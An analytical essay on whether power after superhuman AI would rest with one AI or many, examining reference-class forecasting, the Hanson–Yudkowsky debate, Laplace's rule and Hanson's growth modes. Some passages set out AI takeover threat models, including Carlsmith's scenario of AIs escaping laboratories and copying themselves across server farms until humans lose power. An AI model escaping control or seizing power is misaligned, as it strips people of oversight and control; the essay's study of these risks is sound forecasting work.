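# One ruling AI or many: reference-class arguments about who would hold power

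## The question and the method of forecasting from past cases

AI systems may one day surpass people at most tasks, including research and military planning. Forecasters disagree about who would hold power after that. Some expect one AI system to rule the world, while others expect power to stay divided among many AIs, people, firms and states. Nobody has observed such a transition, so both camps argue from past cases such as the origin of life, the spread of farming and industry, empires, markets and technology races. Different periods of history support different answers, so a forecast depends largely on which cases the forecaster chooses.

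Suppose that three companies in two countries each run AI systems that outperform people at nearly all work. In one outcome, a system at one company learns to improve itself so quickly that within months it can break into any computer, outplan any army and block its rivals' research. From then on it decides what happens. In another outcome, the three companies' systems improve at a similar pace. Customers, governments and armies all use them, and if any party tries to take control, others are strong enough to stop it. The dispute is about which outcome is more likely, and by how much.

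### Singletons and decisive advantages

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the one-ruler outcome its usual name, "singleton." *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

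The definition leaves open what the agency is. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine and a moral code that enforces itself once enough agents follow it. So the world could have a single ruler with no AI in charge. A singleton can also contain many groups with different goals, as a liberal state does. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. His prediction has no date, so someone can accept it and still doubt that the first AIs to surpass people will bring about a singleton.

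A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world against all opposition. The holder may choose not to use it, and a singleton can also form by treaty without anyone having had such a lead. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

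The answer also depends on whether one measures wealth or military force. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion hosted by Katja Grace (2014), participants considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete everyone else. One participant objected that the estimate was too high, since a team able to overpower the world's armies would not need to outproduce the world's economies. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to get away with stealing the world's resources. The wealthiest group may therefore not be the strongest militarily, which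 matters for any argument based only on wealth statistics.

In a unipolar outcome, one AI, or one group acting as a unit, holds control. In a multipolar outcome, several independent parties hold power, perhaps in very unequal shares, and none can rule the rest. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, explains why the difference matters to people concerned with safety. Suppose each superintelligence has a ten percent chance of being aligned, meaning it pursues what humans want. If a single superintelligence is in charge, humanity has about a ten percent chance of a safe outcome. If there are many, about a tenth of them would advocate for humanity, which is the better prospect according to the draft, as long as the aligned ones reach a critical mass.

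Evidence that power will stay divided among AIs settles only part of what most people want to know, because a multipolar outcome could still leave humans with no power. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in blog posts in 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky remarked that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group will not race ahead of humans. Hanson replied that AIs would need institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would put those institutions at risk.

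### What counts as one AI

"One AI" can mean a single running system that makes its own decisions and needs no help from other AIs. It can also mean one model that a company trains once and then runs as a great many parallel copies, each with a separate task. Or it can mean a coalition of different AIs that agree to act together. If copies of one company's model did most of the world's work, there would be one dominant AI if we counted models, but millions of AIs if we counted running systems. Which count matters for power depends on whether the copies would act as one.

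Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, draws related distinctions. An AI agent has a *unilateral* decisive strategic advantage over humanity if it could take over without the cooperation of other AI agents. A set of agents has a *coordination* advantage if they would succeed by acting together and are able to coordinate. Carlsmith also describes takeovers without coordination. One agent escapes from a laboratory and copies itself across server farms in one country, and another does the same elsewhere, perhaps without knowing about the first. If this happens often enough and people cannot contain it, humans lose all power, but the world still has no singleton, and the AIs may be fighting one another.

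A person, firm or state that rules by means of AI is a separate case, because the AI supplies the advantage but humans make the decisions. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask who prevails in a conflict. If a president can order the system to stop, and it stops, the president rules. It also matters which humans hold the advantage. In the 2014 discussion, Grace accepted that the United States might have been able to dominate the world with its first atomic bombs, but thought that any small group involved would have found this hard.

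Who would rule affects which past cases are relevant. As Carlsmith observes, no human today could take over the world without the cooperation of other humans. Every conqueror and coup leader in history has needed that cooperation. An AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials might not need it, and neither might a person who commands such an AI, so the record of human rulers may understate how far power could concentrate.

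### Forecasting from past cases

A reference class is the set of past cases to which a new case is said to belong. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that set. A forecaster who takes the outside view predicts from the base rate and sets aside most details of the new case, whereas one who takes the inside view reasons about the causes at work in it.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who named the two views with Amos Tversky, learned the difference from his own failure. In 1976 he was on a team writing a high-school course on judgment and decision making in Israel. After about a year of good progress, the members wrote down how long they thought the rest would take. Their estimates came to about two years, but the book took eight. Jason Collins notes in *The outside view* that even the team's curriculum expert did not use the outside view at first.

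In its simplest form, the method uses the mean completion time or cost overrun of similar past projects as the forecast. Collins reports that decision makers have used such forecasts for the Edinburgh tram and for Crossrail, the railway under London.

Forecasting from past cases works best on problems like predicting when students will finish their homework. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, imagines a forecaster with records of well over a hundred assignments. In a typical record, a student planned to finish 10 days before the deadline and finished 1 day before it. A new student planned to finish the last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early and finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. The student now plans to finish the next one 8 days early. Yudkowsky forecasts 1 day, whatever reasons the student gives for why this time will be different.

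A forecaster could also add the student's average past delay to the new plan. The three delays were 9, 8 and 8 days, an average of eight and a third, so a plan to finish 8 days early becomes a forecast of finishing about eight hours late. When past cases are this similar, the choice of calculation makes little difference. The two forecasts here are less than two days apart, and both are far from the student's own estimate.

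The records are invented, but experiments have found the same pattern. Yudkowsky cites one in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When asked, they correctly said they had usually finished similar work one day before the deadline, so they knew the base rate but had not used it. In another experiment, people who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before on average, so the extra detail had made the forecast worse.

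Yudkowsky says the method works here because there are many past cases, and they are as similar to the new case as they are to each other. The forecaster also chose the new case by the same criterion as the old ones, and roughly the same forces are at work each time. He compares it to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar balls. He set out the example to argue that forecasts about self-improving AI lack these features.

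### How far the evidence for base rates reaches

Psychologists have good evidence that people neglect base rates and judge less accurately as a result. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) drew on this research in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* to argue that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and ignore the statistics of the past. They base their forecasts on plans and scenarios instead, and the forecasts come out too optimistic. Kahneman and Lovallo wrote that forecasting from similar past cases (the outside view) is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate" than forecasting from the details of the case at hand (the inside view), if people apply both with equal intelligence and skill.

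Later support comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, in which volunteers assigned probabilities to questions about world affairs, mostly ones that would be settled within about a year. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023) cites Tetlock and Dan Gardner's finding that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. This finding describes the habits of good forecasters, so it cannot show how much of their success is due to the base rate. It also doesn't support using the base rate alone, since forecasters return to the inside view when they adjust it.

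All of this evidence concerns questions with earlier cases to count and answers that arrive soon enough to check. Much of it also concerns people's optimism about their own plans. The outside view improves forecasts about homework partly because everyone errs in the same direction. Nobody has shown that forecasters err in a consistent direction about who will rule after a change in technology, so there is no known bias for the base rate to correct.

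Freitas-Groff accepts that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented but still recommends starting with base rates. He argues that a method with a good record on questions people can check is a sensible one to try on questions they can't. He adds that most people are bad at judging probabilities close to zero or one, and that counting past cases at least puts their estimates in the right region. That seems a fair case for beginning with history, but it gives no reason to trust the resulting number as much as the forecast about the homework.

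### The odds in 2008

Hanson put figures on his disagreement with Yudkowsky on 18 November 2008, near the start of their exchange. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, and that long-term historical trends are a guide to the future, though not a strong one. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it at less than 1 percent and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%". Yudkowsky had not supplied that figure himself.

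The event is defined narrowly, and excludes both a slow, visible rise by one company's AI and a state conquering the world with AI weapons. Hanson also expected emulations, which are software copies of human brains, to arrive before hand-coded AI, and this by itself may have lowered his estimate. If, hypothetically, he gave hand-coded AI a one in four chance of coming first and thought the sudden leap possible only in that case, an overall probability of 1 percent would mean a 4 percent chance of the leap if hand-coded AI did come first. A low probability for this event is compatible with a considerably higher probability of some kind of unipolar outcome.

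"Suddenly" could also mean different lengths of time. Hanson understood Yudkowsky to expect a rise to world power within a few weeks. Yudkowsky answered that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping such a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

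Both men also argued from the inside, by reasoning about causes. Hanson, who relied more heavily on historical trends, asked how many deep insights into the design of minds an AI project would need in order to leave the rest behind. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, which he considered nowhere near enough, and he had seen little sign in AI research of so many discoveries coming so close together.

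"Hand-coded", the term that has aged the most, describes an AI whose abilities programmers write out themselves. Cyc, a project that Hanson favoured, was an attempt to build one. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the debate, explains that Cyc's builders entered facts about the world by hand into a vast database of logical connections. Today's leading systems get their abilities from training, in which developers write a learning procedure and run it on enormous quantities of data. Taken literally, the 2008 figures are about a kind of AI that the leading companies do not build.

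The underlying disagreement does not depend on how the AI is built. By 2011 Hanson was stating his view in terms of projects. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, he called it quite unlikely that one AI team could find an innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to ruling the world within a few weeks. *Tracing the steps* records that he asked that year whether a small nucleus would come to control all resources or whether the whole civilisation would take part. That question applies equally well to trained systems.

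## How the choice of past cases decides the forecast

History contains both kinds of transition that Hanson described. All known organisms descend from one early form of life, so a small nucleus filled the planet. Farming spread to many peoples, and none of them came to rule the rest. Forecasters who start from the origin of life will tend to expect one AI to take control, while those who start from farming will tend to expect power to stay divided. Each side can keep answering the other's cases with more cases that fit its own forecast. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, the 2010 essay with the homework example.

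### Three outcomes and three precedents

A contributor to the blog Less Wrong, writing as "taw", put the expectation of superintelligent machines in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, and claimed that no such belief had ever come true. Hanson compared the arrival of AI to the few occasions when the world economy began to grow much faster, such as the start of farming and of industry. Yudkowsky later wrote that if he had to choose a class, he would pick the origin of life and the moment when human designers joined evolution as a source of new designs. He would conclude from those cases that people who expect things to go on roughly as before will look far too cautious.

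Each reference class gives its own forecast, and each could look right afterwards. If one AI suddenly takes over, people will say that the event resembled the origin of life and not the invention of farming. If the whole world economy speeds up, they will say that it resembled farming and not the origin of life. If nothing much happens, they will say that the excitement resembled expectations of the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. All three verdicts would be reasonable, but nobody can use them in advance, because only the outcome will show which resemblance mattered.

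This means that a precedent can fit the outcome afterwards without having been a good guide to it. One of the three classes could still be a better guide than the others. After any horse race, someone can find some way in which the winner resembled earlier winners, but some bettors still do better than others.

Yudkowsky preferred to give up analogy and reason about causes, though he accepted that this would yield only weak and vague predictions. One was that some AI will eventually improve itself locally, ahead of the rest of the economy. He thought the start of self-improving AI would differ so much from the origin of life and the farming revolution that arguments from similarity to them were weak.

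He defined the game more exactly in 2012, in an online exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI might work like Google Maps, which gives advice and leaves the user to act on it. Yudkowsky replied that such comparisons tend to become reference class tennis, and gave three marks by which to recognise it:

- There are many possible classes, and everyone taking part has a different favourite.
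- The new case differs from the past cases more than the past cases differ from each other. The past cases may not even form a natural group, if someone picked them because they turned out the same way.
- People use the class to stop the debate, for instance by saying that it always happens like this, or that looking at the details would be irrational.

In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson quotes some examples of how forecasts depend on the choice of past cases. Perry Metzger had argued that evolution never stops, so the future will be as violent as nature. The inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured the class of things that improve as steadily as computer chips do. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson favoured farming and industry, and predicted from them that many AIs would compete in a harsh economy.

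The test of how much a new case differs from past ones needs an agreed measure of difference, even though it looks like the easiest test to apply. If we compare growth rates, an AI boom could be one more acceleration, no more unusual than the ones that came with farming and industry. But if we compare who does the thinking, AI stands apart, because people ran both farming and industry. Two people can therefore apply the same test to the same cases and disagree about whether AI belongs with them.

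### The reference class problem in philosophy

Philosophers of probability have known about this difficulty since the nineteenth century and call it the reference class problem. The logician John Venn imagined John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis who is thinking of moving to Madeira. Suppose that nine in ten English people suffer from living there, and that nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. Both statistics can be true, and Smith belongs to both groups, so one is a reason for him to stay and the other is a reason to go.

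Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For Smith, that would be English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira, if anyone had kept statistics on them. But a narrower class has fewer members, and eventually too few to give a reliable frequency. For AI, the narrowest class is AIs that have surpassed people at most tasks and then competed for power, and it has no members. Any usable class has to be wider, and forecasters can widen it in many ways.

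The same trouble arises with ordinary forecasts. *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), an essay by a forecaster with a strong tournament record, gives the example of predicting how long the North Korean ruler Kim Jong Un will live. Men in his country have a life expectancy of 68. His brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. One could also look at dictators, or only at dictators of small countries. One could narrow the class further to dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's ruler was killed after giving up his weapons programme, but Kim is the only member of that class.

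The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of the reference class problem arise for all the main accounts of probability, including those that deny that probabilities are frequencies. Any probability is relative to some description of the case, and a different true description may lead to a different number.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can efficiently minimise the reference class problem across a large set of predictions but cannot solve it for an individual one. An insurer can use such tools to sort a million customers into classes that work well overall, and still not know the one true probability that a particular customer will die this year. A forecast of who will hold power after AI surpasses people concerns a single event, so these tools do not help with it.

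### Four cases and a formula

A small calculation shows how much the choice of reference class matters. It uses four transitions: the origin of life, the rise of human intelligence, farming and industry. The first two count as takeovers here because one lineage came to dominate each time, while the other two do not because no single group ended up in control of the world. Each label is open to dispute and is used only to illustrate the calculation.

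The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if an outcome occurred s times in n cases, the probability that it will occur next time is (s+1)/(n+2). This rule follows from assuming, before seeing any cases, that every underlying frequency p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the chance of two takeovers in two cases is p², so seeing two takeovers makes high values of p more likely and low values less likely. Weighted by p², the average of p is the integral of p³ divided by the integral of p², which is 1/4 divided by 1/3, or 3/4.

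Freitas-Groff uses a different starting assumption for his estimates from past inventions. It gives more weight to frequencies near 0 and 1, which changes the rule to (s+½)/(n+1).

| Cases counted | Takeovers | Laplace's rule | Freitas-Groff's variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Life, human intelligence | 2 of 2 | 75% | 83% |
| Farming, industry | 0 of 2 | 25% | 17% |
| All four | 2 of 4 | 50% | 50% |

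Changing the formula moves the forecast by at most 8 percentage points, while changing the class can move it by up to 50 points under Laplace's rule and up to 67 under the variant. Four cases make fifteen possible classes, with Laplace estimates of 25, 33, 40, 50, 60, 67 and 75 percent, so someone who wants a particular answer has many classes to choose from.

Using all four cases gives a forecast of 50 percent, the same as the rule gives someone who knows no history. The four cases do narrow the range slightly. With no cases, nine-tenths of the probability lies on frequencies between 5 and 95 percent, and with all four it lies between about 19 and 81 percent. But this narrowing depends on treating the four transitions as draws from the same distribution, which is the point in dispute.

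The forecast also depends on how each past case is labelled, even when the facts stay the same. Humans dominate other species, but they have never acted as a single agent, and rival states still divide the world. If a takeover requires one decision-maker, human intelligence counts as a transition without a takeover. The forecast from the first pair then falls from 75 percent to 50 percent, and the forecast from all four cases is 33 percent.

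### Hanson's defence

Since 2008, Hanson has denied claiming that his outside view is the only one or the best one. Soon after he published his comparison of AI with past jumps in growth, Yudkowsky posted a parable in which Plato reasons that death is like sleep, and that souls must therefore survive in Hades. Hanson took it as an attack on his method and replied in *Parsing The Parable* that he had made no such claim. He wrote that every statistical analysis of related cases requires someone to judge which cases to include, which variables describe them and what kind of model connects them. Uncertainty makes these judgements harder, he argued, but it also makes causal reasoning harder, since that too requires picking a few factors and ignoring the rest. He saw no general reason why causal reasoning should be more reliable under uncertainty.

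The two men argued about it again under the 2010 essay. Hanson objected that he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, so it was unfair to say he was trying to end the discussion. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson did not usually do this, but maintained that he had done so in the 2008 post. There Hanson had warned readers to expect "excuses" for treating AI as an exception, and had suggested that people favour inside views partly to show off their knowledge. Another participant defended Hanson, arguing that he had only said which kinds of argument were unlikely to change his mind.

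Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how people should expect aliens to behave. Hanson thought the obvious reference class was past contact between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why one should not find a trend in those contacts, with more advanced technology bringing more peaceful contact, and extend it to predict extremely peaceful aliens. He thought Hanson reasoned in much this way when arguing that AIs would trade with humans. Two people can therefore agree on the class and still make different forecasts if one uses the average of the cases and the other uses the trend.

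Hanson answers most fully in *Foom Debate, Again*. He calls past jumps in growth a "useful if weak" guide to how often such events happen, what causes them and how unequally the gains fall, but he doesn't claim that a hidden law forces the next transition to resemble earlier ones. To decide which cases resemble each other, he would use concepts that a large research community has already tested on related problems. For AI that could transform the world's productive capacity, he thinks the right community is economists who study growth. Yudkowsky's key concept, a change in the "basic" structure of the process that finds new designs, has not been tested in this way, and whether a change counts as basic is a matter of judgement.

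Hanson also argues that the ability of AIs to redesign their own minds is unlikely to cause a sudden, lasting jump in growth, unless there is some special reason to think it unusually powerful. It would be one more factor affecting growth, and although many dozens of these have appeared, disappeared or changed in importance over the last few million years, growth has jumped this way only three times.

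Tested concepts deserve more trust than new ones, and Hanson's requirement that forecasters use them keeps people from inventing a category to suit their conclusion. But economists mostly tested their concepts on human economies, over decades or a few centuries, and success there doesn't show that the concepts will work for systems that rewrite themselves. Hanson's rule also excludes many classes but leaves a choice between fields. Evolutionary biologists have well-tested concepts too, and a forecaster who used those might group the cases differently. His argument from the number of factors also depends on how finely one divides them. Yudkowsky would answer that self-redesign is not a typical factor, and counting factors cannot settle that causal claim.

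### Refusing to play

When Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that it was better to discuss mechanisms than to trade analogies, another participant called this a way to win at tennis while pretending not to play. He thought Yudkowsky had simply chosen his own class for AI, things best understood from their low-level details regardless of how similar things had worked out before. Yudkowsky replied that by this logic atheism is a religion and bald is a hair colour. The critic also objected that the three marks describe people who are reasoning badly, so to accuse someone of playing is to assume that they are wrong.

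Reasoning about causes is a different method because it doesn't require a list of similar events. Engineers landed people on the Moon with no earlier crewed landing to learn from. But trusting the method in a given case requires some idea of how well it works in similar cases, and experts who reasoned carefully about causes have often been wrong about politics and the economy. Hanson made this point in 2008, when he suggested that Yudkowsky must think reasoning about future AI is more like aerospace engineering than like planning a project. That comparison also uses a reference class, one made up of forecasts instead of events.

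A participant in the 2010 discussion proposed testing the two methods by collecting old disagreements and counting how often the side that argued from similar cases had been right. Yudkowsky expected such arguments to do worse as the new case became less like the old ones. He also thought both sides could cheat. Those arguing from similar cases could choose a reference class after the outcome was known and claim a prediction that nobody had made, while those arguing from causes could point to the one person in a crowd who had guessed correctly. A list of famous disputes would also include too many surprising outcomes, because people tend to forget disputes with obvious answers. Yudkowsky wanted both sides to state their expectations in advance.

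### What a spread of answers can tell

Freitas-Groff finds the tennis objection "informative but not all that damning". He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of their frequencies can show what range of estimates is reasonable. The spread also shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. Among his own classes, the effect of humans on other species most supports worry about AI.

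His figures also show that a single class can produce very different answers. His estimates of the share of resources a newly dominant species takes run from less than one part in ten billion to 50 percent. Some of them measure land, others measure biomass, and some adjust for humans being an exceptional species. Across all his classes, he estimates that AI would control between 5 and 60 percent of humanity's present resources. These figures describe AIs as a group, so even 60 percent would be compatible with many AIs that keep each other in check.

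A range of this kind is informative only if the classes behind it are well chosen. Anyone can widen it by adding an extreme class, or make the middle look better supported than it is by adding several versions of the same class. This objection doesn't apply to a conditional forecast, such as "about 25 percent, if AI resembles farming and industry." Others can examine that claim and see where they disagree because it states its main assumption, which the figure of 25 percent alone would leave out.

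Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical. In the subtitle of their essay on forecasts of AI catastrophe, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that speculation "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". Laplace's rule can easily do this, because it turns two disputed labels into a percentage that looks like a measurement. A forecaster who replied to them argued that probabilities still let people express their expectations with more nuance, even about unique events.

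### From reference class to analogy

Some of the confusion comes from the term "outside view," which originally meant forecasting from the statistics of similar cases. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI forecasting, proposed that people stop using the term. By then he was hearing people use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The evidence from homework and forecasting tournaments supports the original method, and he thought the other practices owed their good reputation to sharing its name.

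His replacement terms distinguish a reference class from an analogy, which may rest on fewer cases and weaker similarities. By that standard, the four transitions above are analogies, as are most of the precedents people cite about who will rule after AI.

Yudkowsky agreed about the problem but doubted the solution. He predicted that people would keep picking cases with the outcome they wanted and call it "reference class forecasting". Good forecasters, he wrote, might extend a straight twenty-year trend by five years, but they do not choose five past events that ended the same way and declare that a sixth belongs with them. Another commenter still found the old terms useful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from arguments about mechanisms. A reviewer of the essay found the distinction between the two views extremely helpful but objected that a permanent ban goes too far. Kokotajlo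 called the reviewer's milder version sensible, though he still stood by his own.

The dispute has since moved to whether AI is a "normal technology", as Narayanan and Kapoor maintain, comparing it to earlier technological revolutions, including the industrial one. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that within two to ten years AI will probably begin to improve itself in a loop, and that the resulting systems will make calculations about the limits of AI irrelevant. If that is correct, past technologies are a poor reference class for AI, though they may be a good one if it is wrong. The two groups choose different precedents because they disagree about whether this will happen.

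*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026) accepts, for the sake of argument, the comparison of AI with the farming and industrial revolutions, and concludes that most people who lived through those changes did not benefit from them, although later generations did. It then suggests that the right base rate might instead come from the emergence of a smarter species. It adds that even if technological revolutions are the right class, there are so few of them, and they differ so much, that beliefs about what has changed could easily outweigh the base rate.

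### Testing a reference class

One practical test these disputes suggest is whether the forecaster chose the class before looking at how its members turned out. The 2026 essay shows how hard this is. Its author concedes that farming and industry inspired the thesis and so cannot also be independent evidence for it. To widen the sample, the author asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations in history, and got farming, writing, metalworking, fossil-fuelled industry, and electricity together with computing and telecommunications. The author then asked for a plausible case that each had at first harmed most of the people it affected, and admits in a footnote that this was a leading question. A safer procedure is to write down a rule for membership, apply it to every event that fits, and keep the cases that don't support the thesis. Hanson's class has such a rule, which requires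 a large, sudden and lasting rise in world growth. But even a written rule gives only partial protection, because everyone already knows how farming and industry turned out.

The class also needs enough cases. With two takeovers in two cases, Laplace's rule gives 75 percent, and one more case would change that to 80 or 60 percent. With about 160 cases, as in the homework example, one more would move the estimate by less than a percentage point. But a large number of cases isn't enough. If taw could list a hundred failed prophecies of a new world, the rule would give the next one a 1/102 chance of coming true, just under 1 percent. That estimate would be of little use if the prophecies failed for reasons that don't apply to machines.

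A forecaster should ask what caused the outcome in the past cases and whether the same cause is at work now. Hanson thinks that farming and industry arose mainly because people found better ways to share innovations. The comparison with AI is therefore stronger if AI companies copy each other quickly, and weaker if one company can keep its methods secret. *Multitudinous outside views* makes a similar point with the price of Tesla shares, which stood at 1,800 dollars after spending 90 percent of the previous year between 200 and 1,000. Neither Tesla's past price nor the share prices of other carmakers were much help in predicting the next six months. The author instead used the prices of options, which are contracts whose value depends on how far traders expect a share to move. In a comment, the author explained that once a forecaster has a good model of how share prices move, the class of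 shares that supplies the numbers matters much less.

Finally, the forecaster needs a clear rule for what counts as one case. Farming began independently in several parts of the world. Someone who counts six origins of farming separately, and industry once, has two takeovers in nine cases, and Laplace's rule gives 27 percent instead of 50. For the question of who will rule, a sensible rule is to count each separate occasion on which some party had a new advantage and could have used it to take control. Independent origins of farming then count separately, but regions that learned farming from their neighbours do not add new cases.

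## Past jumps in growth: humans, farming and industry

The main historical case for a multipolar outcome comes from Hanson's growth modes, which are long periods in which the world's total capacity doubled at a roughly steady rate. Each mode began with a jump to much faster growth. Hanson argues that the groups that led later jumps gained a smaller advantage over everyone else than those that led earlier ones. If AI brings another jump, this pattern suggests power will stay divided.

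### Four modes of growth

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Most of the estimates came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who derived them from population figures. Until the last few centuries, most people lived close to subsistence, so population was a fair guide to output. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer estimates, based largely on genetic evidence, which put the population at about 10,000 two million years ago. This gave him 54 data points.

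He then looked for a few steadily doubling curves that would together reproduce the data. His preferred version combines them with the formula C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), where x is the old economy, y is the new one, and a sets how abruptly the new one takes over. If a is 1, the total, C, is the sum of the two. If a is very large, C switches at once to whichever is larger, and if a is close to 0, the change is very slow. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for farming, which largely replaced foraging, and 0.094 for industry, which grew alongside farming and improved it.

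Hanson also included an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, although brain size is not a measure of output.

| What grew | When the mode became dominant | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | unknown | about 16 |
| Foragers | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 8.9 |
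| Farmers | 4856 BC | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | about 140 times | more than 9.2 |

The date for industry looks odd because it marks when the new mode overtakes the old one in the fitted curve. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, which in his model is the middle of a slow change towards a doubling time of 6.3 years.

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that the next increase in speed would be about as large as one of the last three. Dividing a doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by those increases gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks, which he called a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

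The precision of the forecast depends on the choice of model. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four curves, which had an average error of 1.8 percent, against 1.7 percent for his preferred model. With the plain sum, the same method gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Two models that fit the past almost equally well give forecasts that range from under two weeks to four years. In another version of the abstract, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

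He was less sure when the next mode would begin. His preferred model gave dates from 1976 to 2120, depending on what he assumed to be similar across modes. When he refitted it using only data up to 1900, it came close to the right doubling time for industry but put the changeover in about 2060 instead of 2020. It also predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, when it actually grew 37-fold.

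Hanson's article for general readers, *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), starts from the observed doubling time of 15 years and past speedups of 60 to 250 times, and forecasts a new doubling time of a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives a longer range, about three weeks to three months. This is closer to the "few weeks to a few months" in his 2022 post *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* on his blog Overcoming Bias.

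### From faster growth to power

Fast growth in the whole economy doesn't show who will control it. Suppose one firm produces a thousandth of world output and begins to double its output every two weeks, while all other output stays constant. After twenty weeks, or ten doublings, it produces more than the rest of the world combined. But if a rival of the same initial size starts doubling at the same rate two weeks later, the leader will stay only twice as large as the rival. The leader's advantage depends on how many times it doubles before others follow.

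A jump in growth could therefore make a short lead matter far more. When output doubles every 15 years, a three-month lead makes the leader about 1 percent larger than its rivals. If the leader doubles every two weeks and its rivals have not yet started to grow that fast, the same three months make it about 90 times larger. For power to stay divided, rivals would have to copy the leader much faster than firms copy each other now.

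Hanson's *History of Transition Inequality*, a June 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, looks at inequality in past transitions. The transition to multicellular organisms produced enormous inequality, as a probably tiny first lineage came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth. Early humans also passed through bottlenecks in which at most a few thousand individuals became the ancestors of everyone alive now. Later waves of people leaving Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones.

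The spread of farming was less one-sided. In Europe, Africa and Bali, about 20 to 50 percent of the later population seems to have come from invading farmers, and the rest from the earlier inhabitants. Local people learned the newcomers' methods quickly enough to survive.

The advantage looks even smaller for industry. Western Europe had about 18 percent of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson thought it unlikely that more than half of people today descend from them. He concluded that Western Europeans had increased their share by a factor of less than 2.5, though they had gained more in output. But a rise from 18 to 50 percent, his own upper limit, is a factor of 2.8. At that limit, Western Europeans would have multiplied about 4.6 times as much as everyone else, whose share would have fallen from 82 to 50 percent. That is still far less than a small lineage gains when it replaces all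 others.

The next day, in *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson offered three reasons for the decline:

- Each doubling of the economy now takes fewer generations, which gives the first group less time to outbreed others before they catch up.
- People have become better at sharing information, so a new method can spread without its inventors displacing everyone else.
- Groups that depend on each other find it harder to displace each other. Britain started the industrial revolution but did not gain much over the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained more over outsiders.

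He inferred that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

Hanson noted that the first reason depends on how long a generation lasts. With human generations of 25 years, foragers had about 9,000 generations per doubling and farmers about 36, while an industrial economy doubles in less than one. But an AI firm might replace its systems with better ones every day. An economy that doubled every two weeks would then have 14 generations per doubling, reversing the trend toward fewer. The other two reasons do not depend on generation times, and he considered them more robust.

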